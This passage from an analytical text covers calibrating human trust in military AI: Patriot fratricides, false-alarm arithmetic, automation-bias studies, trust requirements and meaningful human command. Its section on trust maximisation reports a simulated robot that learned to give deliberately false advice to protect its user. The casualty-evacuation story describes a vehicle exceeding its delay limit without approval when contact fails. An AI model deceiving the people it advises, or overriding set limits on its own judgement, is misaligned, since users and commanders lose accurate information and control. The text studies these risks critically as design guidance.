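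Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, but found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

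Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, drawing on a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, gives a different account, in which the system recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, likewise reports that the military's investigation attributed the death to operators at two batteries. The disagreement matters for design because an operator who approves too readily needs better evidence on the screen and a reason to look at it, while an officer who has forgotten the system's mode needs a display that makes the mode obvious.

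Some crews knew that the system made mistakes. A reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, quoted in the AI Incident Database, described operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist or were American aircraft. However, an operator cannot judge whether a particular track is false just from knowing that some are, especially with a minute to decide.

### How reliance changed afterwards

The Patriot did work against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The board thought a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, though, there were some 41,000 allied flights alongside those nine missiles.

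After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask first, so Hawley thinks the decision took the Patriot out of combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. Within two weeks, reliance on the system had gone from almost unconditional to almost none, and neither level matched what it could do.

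The Army was more selective in its later changes. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Under the Army manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. They typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. These rules are sensible if the computer has classified the object correctly. But the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the rule for aircraft would not have protected the plane.

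### Why most alarms can be false

The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles matters because even an accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a system watches 100,000 tracks, of which one in 1,000 is hostile. It detects 99% of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It gives 99 correct alarms on the 100 hostile tracks and 999 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are correct.

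In general, if a fraction $p$ of tracks is hostile, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$

Better detection hardly improves this figure. Even if the system caught every hostile track, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. The proportion of tracks that are hostile has the largest effect. If half of all tracks were hostile, as they might be in a heavy attack, 99% of the original system's alarms would be correct. An officer who learned to rely on the system in those conditions would trust its alarms too much when most aircraft were friendly.

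The Patriot's launches in Iraq had a better record than this example. By Hawley's count, nine of eleven engagements were against real missiles. But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill people.

The same warning system can also produce distrust in one crew and unthinking habit in another. One crew might investigate every alarm and find that ten out of eleven are false. With the illustrative weights of the Beta model, that crew's trust would settle near 0.04. Another crew might judge the system by everything on the screen, including the thousands of harmless tracks that it correctly leaves unmarked. By that count, the system is right 99% of the time, and the crew's trust would settle near 0.98. Both crews have counted correctly, but the first will be slow to act on a real alarm, and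 the second will tend to accept the next false one.

Training can create the same habit. If nearly every alarm in an exercise is real, because instructors don't want to waste time on false ones, the crew learns that alarms mean threats. A designer can reduce both problems by showing separately how often an alarm is right and how often the absence of one is right, in the crew's current conditions. In the example, an alarm is right 9% of the time, but only one of the 98,902 tracks without an alarm is hostile.

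### Overtrust in experiments and surveys

People also defer to machines they have no good reason to trust. In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its mark, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their minds. When the advice contradicted their judgement, they reversed it in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second, although the advice was random and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

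The participants were not trained operators, and they could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory. Some deference would have been reasonable if the robot had been competent. But warning them that the robot was fallible evidently did not prevent overtrust, so designers should not rely on a warning in the manual to prevent it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. An officer who has taken one short course may therefore need closer supervision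 than one who has taken none, though the experiment compared people's existing knowledge and did not test a course.

American officers seem more cautious in surveys. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, surveyed students at American war colleges and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on conditions such as human oversight. This is encouraging, but the surveys measured their attitudes, not what they do when they have a minute to decide.

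### The Minab school strike

A recent case shows how hard it can be to establish whether people relied too much on a machine. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary American assessment had also found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) described an investigation whose findings the Pentagon had still not released. They remained unpublished on 23 October.

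No published official finding establishes what part AI played. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI or other software was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, recommended it for attack. Those sources thought that some staff had trusted Maven too much. The two accounts are compatible, because relying too much on software is a human error.

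According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and Pentagon officials maintain that human commanders make such decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Published inquiries into the Patriot cases support that concern, but none yet does so for Minab.

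### Trusting a machine and relying on it

Some philosophers would object to any requirement about trust in machines. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed when something they merely relied on fails. When an instrument such as a river gauge fails, its users may be disappointed, but it has not betrayed them. Mark Ryan applied a similar argument to AI in 2020, concluding that people can rely on it but cannot properly trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot bear responsibility.

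A good argument against treating a machine as a moral partner is that it can give people false expectations. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of a rescuer who imagines a search robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it is running a simple decision loop. The rescuer may expect it to come back for them. Talk of trusting a machine can also draw attention away from the people who built it and sent it out.

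But trust in Lee and See's sense does not require the machine to have any goodwill, and measuring it helps to explain what the user does. The objection still means that a contract or specification should state the desired reliance in terms of behaviour. When the behaviour is wrong, ratings of trust can help to explain why.

### Writing the requirement

A usable trust requirement names a situation, how much operators should rely on the system in that situation, a measure of that reliance, and the amount of error the army will tolerate. "Operators shall trust the system" is useless as a requirement because no test could show whether a system met it. "Operators shall rate their trust at six out of seven" is testable, but a supplier could meet it with a persuasive demonstration.

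The reliance wanted depends on the stakes as well as on accuracy. Suppose a needless evacuation costs $C$ and a late response to a real flood costs $L$, and that there is no time to check. If an alarm is right with probability $q$, acting at once is better when

$q > \frac{C}{C+L}$

If a late response is 50 times as bad as a needless evacuation, an officer should act when the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. An alarm that is right only 9% of the time meets that threshold. If acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real one, the threshold is 50%, and the same alarm does not justify acting. When there is time to check the alarm, checking is usually better than either acting immediately or ignoring it, so the description of the situation should include the time available.

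For the flood-warning system whose sensors work poorly under ice, part of the requirement might look like this. The limits are invented, and a real army would set its own.

| Situation | Reliance wanted | Measure | Error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, alarm, 15 minutes to spare | Start the evacuation at once | Time from alarm to order | Over two minutes in at most 5% of drills |
| Open water, alarm, two hours to spare | Check the river, then decide | Check before the order | No check in at most 5% of drills |
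| Open water, no alarm | Keep to routine patrols | Extra patrols | Extra patrols on at most 10% of quiet nights |
| Ice, no alarm | Post a watcher on the bank | Watcher in place | No watcher in at most 1% of drills |

The last limit is the strictest because the system misses four in ten floods under ice and nothing on the screen reveals a miss. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that the damage a failing machine can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. Tolerances should therefore be tighter where the task is more dangerous or the correction slower. Scharre also makes effective control depend on whether operators can predict when a system will fail, as the officer must do under the rows about ice and open water.

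The situations should be ones that the crew can recognise without the machine's help. For example, a rule that applies "after two days below zero" still works if the sensors freeze without reporting anything, unlike one that applies "when the sensors report a fault". Similarly, in the Tornado's case, the crew could not have known that the classification was wrong, but they did know that they had no proper link to headquarters. A requirement could have been written for more scrutiny in that condition, whatever symbol appeared on the screen.

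### Measuring reliance

Each of the usual measures of trust can mislead. Questionnaires are quick. Webb and Hunt mention a 14-item scale that Kristin Schaefer published in 2016, but they also cite a finding by Meia Chita-Tegmark and colleagues that people interpret the words in trust questionnaires differently and find some questions ambiguous. A questionnaire is most useful before a mission, to identify users who start with unusually high or low trust.

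An agreement rate measures how often a user follows a system's recommendations, but not whether the user can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One officer follows those 90 and rejects the other ten. Another follows 81 of the right ones and nine of the wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 90%, but the second officer is as likely to follow a wrong recommendation as a right one. To detect the difference, testers have to insert errors and report both how often users reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

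Testers can partly fill this gap by recording whether an officer consulted a second source before deciding and whether the result affected the decision. The second record matters because people can learn to open a camera image and close it without looking. Hawley says developers have sometimes claimed to meet the Pentagon's demand for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

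Some behavioural measures work during a mission. Webb and Hunt cite evidence that eye movements and pupil size can indicate trust, and they have examined whether people and robots synchronise their movements when trust is higher. Such measures don't interrupt anyone, but their meaning is less certain, since an officer may stare at a screen out of distrust or because the text is too small. These measures would be better used to prompt a closer look than to decide whether to accept a system.

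An acceptance test then needs enough trials to show that each error rate is below its limit. A single average across all situations would not be enough, because too much reliance under ice could cancel out too little in summer.

### Trust that is good enough for the task

A fixed requirement cannot cover everything that happens on a mission. Webb and Hunt propose that teams keep trust "good enough" for the task at hand, which they call trust satisficing. Much earlier research concentrated on repairing trust after an error, but Webb and Hunt point out that trust can also become insufficient without an error, when the task changes and requires more of it.

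Suppose a robot is searching an empty warehouse after an earthquake, and its team trusts it enough to let it choose its own route. It then finds a person trapped under a beam, and somebody has to decide whether it should stay or continue the search. The robot's abilities haven't changed, but this decision involves a value judgement and a possible death, so leaving it to the robot would require more trust than letting it choose a route.

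The team could try to raise its trust in the robot, for example by asking it to explain its plan, or lower the trust that the task requires by giving a person more control. If a rescuer steers the robot and decides what it does next, the team needs to trust only its motors and camera. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when such changes should happen and who is responsible after each one. In their example, if a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help to evacuate, it should refer the choice to a human teammate.

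Lowering the required trust takes up somebody's time and attention. Hawley warns that operators who control an air defence system too closely could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. Taking control also helps only if the person is ready. Major General Michael Vane described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Somebody who has watched a screen for hours without incident may need longer than a minute to understand what is happening.

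Calibrating trust requires a maximum as well as the minimum that "good enough" suggests. Webb and Hunt allow for reducing trust when a robot's abilities no longer match the task, but they are less careful about trust priming, in which trainers shape people's picture of a robot before a mission. Explaining where the robot is likely to fail can improve calibration. But they also cite an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy and effective people thought it was. An army therefore needs to check that its briefings are true, because a briefing could raise trust without any change in the machine.

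Their proposal is a framework, and they have not shown that teams that follow it perform better. Its most useful idea for a designer is that when people trust a machine too little for its job, giving the machine a smaller job is sometimes better than trying to increase their trust.

### Why the machine should not maximise trust

If an engineer puts a machine's estimate of its user's trust into its objective function, the machine could withhold warnings the user needs. Suppose the flood-warning system has detected a pattern that precedes a flood 9% of the time, and the officer counts a quiet night without an alarm as a success. With the Beta model's illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, an alarm adds on average 1.8 points of evidence in the system's favour and 45.5 against it, while silence adds 18.2 in its favour and 4.5 against. A system that maximised trust would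 therefore stay silent, even though the officer ought to evacuate at any probability above 2%.

Leaving trust out of the objective does not remove the danger if the machine can still predict how trust affects behaviour. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that enters buildings ahead of a person and recommends whether to put on heavy protective gear. The robot's only goal was to limit harm and lost time. In one version, a person with little trust in the robot ignored its advice and used their own judgement, while in another they tended to do the opposite of what it recommended.

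In the second version, the robot learned to give false advice. When trust is 0.2 and the robot is sure that there is danger inside, the person wears the gear with a probability of 0.2 if the robot recommends it and 0.8 if the robot advises against it. The simulation counted harm as 1 with the gear and 100 without, so expected harm is about 80 with honest advice and about 21 with false advice. A robot that gives enough weight to harm will therefore mislead the person to protect them. Because its advice then turns out to be wrong, trust falls further, and false advice becomes even more effective at the next building.

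Guo and colleagues did not test this on people, and few officers would reliably do the opposite of what a machine advised. The result still matters because the robot's deception followed from an ordinary goal combined with a model of the user, without anyone programming it to deceive.

To address this, they added a bonus whenever the robot's action increased trust, and the bonus shrank as the mission went on. They kept the task reward, citing Chen and colleagues' finding that maximising trust alone may not improve a team's performance. The bonus makes sense in the simulation because trust there rises only when advice proves correct, so rewarding trust amounts to rewarding accuracy. Outside the simulation, trust can rise for other reasons, such as the explanations in Dzindolet's experiments, and a machine with a trust bonus could learn to offer explanations to raise trust.

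A safer design rewards accurate advice directly and makes honesty a constraint. The machine can still use its estimate of trust to decide when to show more evidence or ask a person to take over. If the officer's trust is too high because the river has frozen, the machine should display the 60% detection rate, even though the officer will then trust it less.

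## Finding out what commanders need and where specifications miss it

The reliance requirements for the flood-warning system assumed that its designers knew what the officer has to decide and how quickly. Designers often learn this late or not at all, because they work from a specification and a commander's needs are hard to specify.

A commander mostly needs four things from a machine: options while there is still time to choose between them, a statement of what is uncertain, predictable behaviour, and priorities the commander can change with a single sentence. A specification usually lists functions and minimum scores on a test set, so a machine can meet all of it and still fail on all four needs.

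### How needs get lost

Suppose the battalion on the river buys software to plan evacuation routes. The operations officer wants two or three workable routes within two minutes, and the staff write this down as "the system shall generate route options". Testers need something they can measure, so the contract requires that 95% of the routes on 500 test maps take at most 5% longer than the best possible route. The engineers find that the score improves when the program runs longer, so they let it run for ten minutes and show only the best route. The software passes its test, but in the field the trucks leave before it produces a route.

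The officer also wants to know how sure the software is that a road is dry. In the contract this becomes an accuracy requirement. In the code it becomes a rule that colours a road green if it has a more than 50% chance of being dry, and red otherwise, so roads at 51% and 99% look the same. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a similar light as an example of instability, because a tiny change in the data flips the colour when the estimate is near 50%.

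Drivers in a convoy need to know what the unmanned lead vehicle will do at a blocked road, but the contract scores it only on how often it gets past. A vehicle that sometimes reverses and sometimes drives through a field can get a perfect score, even though the drivers behind can't tell which to plan for. Soldiers may also invent their own explanations for what a machine does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps close to the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily mistake this for attachment, when a quirk in the reward function makes the vehicle favour a familiar beacon that the sergeant carries. Soldiers who believe the vehicle is attached to the sergeant will predict the wrong behaviour when the sergeant hands the beacon to somebody else.

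At four o'clock the commander wants the patients from the village clinic to leave first. The staff had asked for adjustable priorities, and the contract listed "configurable priorities" as a function. The supplier's engineers delivered this function as a settings file that a technician can edit before start-up, so the commander can't use it now.

Both sides in this example had good reason to want fixed numbers, because a supplier needs to know when the work is finished and an army needs grounds for refusing a bad product. The remedy is to test whether the product meets the officer's need, for example by timing how long an officer takes to get three usable routes.

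Larwood and colleagues want engineers to look for such failures during design by marking every point where information passes between person and machine and asking what could go wrong there. Their example is an imaginary assistant that recommends to air traffic controllers the order in which aircraft should land. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The assistant's recommended order might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. The controller might then ignore the assistant, or follow it without understanding why. An accuracy score would not reveal these problems, because every recommendation could be correct when it appeared.

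### What engineers and policy specialists said

Part of the problem is how armed forces organise the work. Seraphin and Miles (2023) write in *Toward a Balanced Approach* that the people who draw up American military requirements sometimes work without close contact with policymakers or technical experts. The paper compares a case in which such contact was missing with one in which it worked.

The first case, from biology, is the US government's pause on new funding for gain-of-function research, which includes experiments on a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The pause began in October 2014 after accidents at federal laboratories, though the accidents had not involved such research. At two public symposiums, scientists objected that the term "gain-of-function" was too broad. The pause had stopped some work on vaccines for seasonal flu, although the policy was not supposed to affect research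 on naturally occurring viruses. An advisory board found that only a small part of the research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and after three years the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects.

The second case is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with eight partner countries. A shared programme office brought together engineers, military users and policy specialists, and a steering board passed technical questions up to senior leaders. Norway got special tyres and a drag chute for icy runways. Export versions have a larger radar signature than American ones because Pentagon officials feared the spread of stealth technology.

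Seraphin and Miles chose these two cases because they were clear-cut, so the cases can illustrate the value of dialogue but can't be used to measure it. The F-35 has also run years late and far over budget, which suggests that good contact between communities doesn't guarantee a well-run programme.

They also interviewed twelve experts from industry and academia, many of whom had held senior posts in government or the armed forces. They asked the technical experts whether programmers could build ethical norms into a system if they had enough time and money, how much such constraints would reduce performance, and how to constrain a system that keeps learning. They asked the policy experts where they got their information about laws and treaties, how these influenced development, and how engineers, policymakers and soldiers could best share what they know.

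The experts did not object to policy constraints in principle. Engineers wanted policymakers and users to understand the technology better, and Seraphin and Miles found that policy and military voices often drowned out technical ones. Three themes stood out:

- **Data and metrics.** Policymakers should help to choose the data a system learns from and the measures it optimises, because a badly chosen measure can lead to behaviour that nobody intended.
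- **Risk.** The acceptable risk depends on the mission, but policy debates seldom start from a realistic one.
- **Language.** Experts do not agree on where autonomy begins. It also tends to arrive through software upgrades, so regulators may never see a finished "autonomous system" to judge.

Seraphin and Miles recommend regular exchanges between the communities, including training for the people who write requirements, and research into tools such as faster ways for an operator to take control. They also want the Pentagon to set up mixed teams that write different policies for training, peacekeeping and intense combat. They want the government to discuss ethical use with allies, competitors and companies.

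Mixed teams would probably have caught the problem with the ten-minute route planner. But none of the interview questions that Seraphin and Miles list asks what a commander needs to know or decide, so their study is more useful for deciding who should be involved than what the requirements should contain.

### Five ways of finding out

Cognitive task analysis starts from decisions that people have already made. An interviewer takes an experienced officer through a real incident several times, asking what the officer noticed, what they expected and what would have changed their mind. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a suitable incident. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. Ramos authorised them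 to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that a system that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, whereas an engineer might conclude that the platoon needed one more sensor.

Such interviews produce a description of the knowledge and reasoning behind a decision. They take hours of experienced officers' time and need a skilled interviewer. They typically fail because people remember a decision as more orderly than it was and cannot explain skills that have become automatic. They also provide little information about situations that a new machine will create.

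Goal-directed task analysis starts with a goal, then identifies the decisions it involves and the information each decision requires. If the goal is to have everyone at the school by six, one decision is when to stop using the road. To make it, the officer must know how high the water is at the lowest point, how fast it is rising and how many people are still below. The result is a tree of goals, decisions and information, which takes several rounds of interviews and corrections to build. It often goes wrong when designers put every item on the screen at once. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) warn in *Coactive Design* that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

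Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis because people depend on each other for more than information. The analyst breaks a task into steps, lists what each step requires, and records how well each team member could perform the step and how well the others could help. A four-colour code rates performers from green, for one who can do the step alone, to red, for one who cannot do it at all.

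The output lists what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Suppose a robot can steer around obstacles but cannot always determine whether it could drive through one. A person helping it must be able to see the obstacle, know that the robot will send a question before it proceeds, and be able to answer it.

The team used this method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a delayed connection. The team placed first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands through a convenient virtual arm, but three of the five attempts would have failed without the clumsy joint-by-joint controls they used for the other 1%. A specification based on average use might have left out those controls.

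One victory doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The analysis also takes continual work, because designers have to update the table as the design changes, and it fails when they don't act on it. Johnson's team recorded a sequence for grasping the hose and replayed it automatically, which removed the operator's chance to check the grip. The table already showed that the robot could not check its own grip, but only after "many frustrating failures" did the team let the operator pause, correct or skip each step. In the competition the robot ran 50 such sequences, half of them without any intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

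Value-sensitive design considers the needs of commanders and also of people who never give the machine an order, such as the casualty in the hospital vehicle. *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) sets out four steps: study the context, identify the values at stake, turn them into design requirements and build prototypes. Umbrello separates values that a design should promote from those it must respect. The hospital vehicle, for instance, should promote the patient's survival and respect their privacy, so one requirement could be that only the people treating them receive their medical data.

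This gives engineers a reason for each requirement, but it requires consulting many groups who may disagree. Designers often mention a value like "dignity" in the introduction without implementing it in the code. A system that uses machine learning may also adapt until it no longer reflects the values its designers built in. Umbrello therefore extends the process over the system's whole life, which adds to the work.

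Rehearsing with a mock-up can reveal needs that nobody thought to mention. Before the software exists, a person in the next room can play its part while a commander and staff work through an evacuation. The designers get a timed record of where the staff waited, misunderstood something or asked for an option that wasn't there. A rehearsal takes a day or more of a busy staff's time, but rewriting finished software would take much more work. The usual mistake is to let the person playing the software respond to hints that no program would understand. A scenario that goes to plan is also a poor test, so the organisers should cut radio contact and change the priorities halfway through.

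### The casualty evacuation in *Meaningful Human Command*

Hepworth and colleagues describe an imaginary machine that meets most of these needs. They use it to argue for meaningful human command, in which the machine has authority to act within the commander's intent and the commander remains accountable. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for instructions that people give a weapon in advance. Her idea was inspired by the directives in which patients say what care they would want if they could no longer speak. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command instead. They object to constant human control because it needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful.

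In their story, a soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery at once. Anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The first crosses open ground and is the fastest, but the enemy is most likely to see the vehicle there. The second runs partly under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a chance that debris will block the way. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and could exhaust the vehicle's battery. For each route, the commander sees estimates of the time, the chance of detection, the energy needed and the chance of a breakdown.

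The commander chooses the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle answers with a back-brief, in which a subordinate repeats the mission, route and main constraints so the commander can correct any misunderstanding.

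On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and starts the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

If the planned journey takes an hour, the limit allows three extra minutes and the detour takes just over four. With a stable patient, most commanders would probably accept the minute over the limit. But the order contained no instruction for a failed radio, and it left unclear whether the 5% applied to each delay or to their sum. If the 7% came on top of the earlier delay, the vehicle was nearly 10% late. The order also contained no instruction for a change in the patient's condition, although a sudden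 haemorrhage would be a strong reason to put speed before concealment.

A back-brief that only repeats the order would not reveal any of the three gaps. A better one would describe how the vehicle will act on the order, for example that it will take up to three extra minutes in total to stay under the trees and will continue if it loses contact. The commander could then object before departure.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the unapproved detour as disciplined initiative, a subordinate's duty to act independently within the commander's intent. That description is fair for an ambulance whose road is blocked. But a machine that relaxes its limits when the radio fails would be far more dangerous if it carried a weapon, so designers need to ask commanders beforehand which limits still apply when contact is lost.

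### Which principles of mission command a machine can meet

Robert Bunker rated the principles of mission command for armed robots in 2020, and the answers of "Yes and No", shortened here to "Partly", are originally his. Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings in the light of their story:

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
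| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes (functional confidence) |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes (functionally bounded) |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust stays at "No" because the vehicle cannot trust the commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the vehicle. The bracketed term "functional confidence" means that the machine has a working model of the mission and its limits but does not understand them as a person would.

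The four improved ratings are for a fictional machine that does what its inventors need, so they describe a goal for designers and are not evidence about existing vehicles. The rating for shared understanding looks the weakest. Hepworth and colleagues write that researchers have measured such understanding only in humans and have not defined it for machines. An army therefore would not know what to test if it wanted to check the "Yes".

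### Does approval at the last moment come too late?

The commander in the story makes the main choices before the vehicle leaves. Whether that would be enough for a weapon is in dispute.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026) that human approval of each strike is the wrong safeguard. By the time a human reviews a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human few options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would be too slow. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that shape its every choice. They describe this in general mathematical terms, without a test or a worked mission.

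Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, similarly argues that Pentagon policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the process of engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

Ramos would let AI inform the decision to use lethal force but wants a person to make it, at least in close ground combat. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to judge which. Ramos argues that software only compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned, and that more data won't enable it to make the same judgment.

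Others want the law to require human involvement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal force. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for judgement on the spot, because a trained human made the wrong decision. It supports the narrower point that a person at the scene can judge only as well as the available information allows. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado also made the final decision, but they had a minute to decide and a false classification on the screen.

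Annett and Giordano are right that a late veto can have almost no effect. Suppose the evacuation software sends every boat to the north bank at four o'clock, and at five asks the commander to approve leaving the south bank until morning. The commander can refuse, but no boat is close enough to help. The last check can still matter, because a commander who writes an intent at noon can include a rule about children but can't know then whether the figure on a particular roof will be a child.

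The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can foresee the facts that would make an action wrong. If they can, instructions given in advance can provide most of the control. If the facts appear only at the scene, somebody must be able to stop the machine, and that person needs enough time, information from a source other than the machine's software, and a real alternative. An "approve" button adds little control if any of these three is missing, which a designer can check in a rehearsal.

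### A requirements table for the evacuation

For the casualty evacuation, the designer can now record each need, the information it calls for, who may change the setting and how quickly. The times are invented, and the commander's staff would have to test them in a rehearsal. The third column, on who may change the setting, probably needs the most discussion. In the table, the medic may put speed first if the patient gets worse, even though this exposes the vehicle to the enemy. Some commanders would refuse to delegate that choice, and an engineer should not settle the matter for them by default.

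| Need | Information the machine gives | Who may change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice of routes | Time, detection risk and breakdown risk for three routes, each with a range | Commander | Routes within 1 minute of the request |
| Priority between concealment and speed | Current priority, and how a change would affect the route | Commander; medic if the patient gets worse | New route within 10 seconds of a spoken order |
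| Limit on delay | Total delay so far and expected arrival time | Commander | Warning before the vehicle commits to a detour |
| Warning about the patient | Vital signs, marked when a sensor is unreliable | Medic or surgeon | Alarm within 5 seconds |
| Known behaviour without radio contact | The rule in force and the time of last contact | Commander, before departure only | Confirmed in the back-brief |
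| No bridge too weak for the vehicle | Bridges excluded, and the source of each weight limit | Engineers, after an inspection | Never during the mission |

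## Separating legal limits from the commander's preferences

The requirements table for the casualty evacuation has a column for who may change each setting, and filling it in is partly a legal task. If engineers treat a legal limit as a preference, a tired commander can switch it off. They can also make the opposite mistake and treat a preference as law, which forces the commander to work around a restriction the law doesn't require.

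### Who may change a requirement

The law sets some requirements, and nobody on a mission can change them. Higher orders, including the rules of engagement, set others, and only the headquarters that issued an order can relax it. The commander may change the rest during the mission, and may also tighten a limit from above. If brigade headquarters forbids vehicles within 500 metres of a school, the battalion commander can extend that to 800 metres but not reduce it to 300.

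Here is how some requirements for the evacuation vehicle sort:

| Requirement | Who fixes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Care for the wounded in order of medical urgency, whichever side they fought for | Law | First Geneva Convention, Article 12; Additional Protocol I, Article 10 |
| Never deliver ammunition in a vehicle marked with the red cross | Law | Additional Protocol I, Article 38 |
| Stay 500 metres from the school | Higher orders | Brigade order |
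| Put concealment before speed | Commander | Order for this trip |

The order in which patients are evacuated is the easiest of these limits to mistake for a commander's preference. The commander may send the clinic's patients out before healthy villagers, but may not put a lightly wounded soldier ahead of a dying enemy. A free-text "priority" field would let the commander give that unlawful order, so the designer should offer only medical categories for ranking patients.

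Some requirements need to be split before they can be sorted. "Keep away from the hospital" combines a legal protection, a distance that headquarters chose and perhaps an extra margin that the commander added. The strength of a bridge belongs in none of these groups, because no order can change it.

### The rules on attacks

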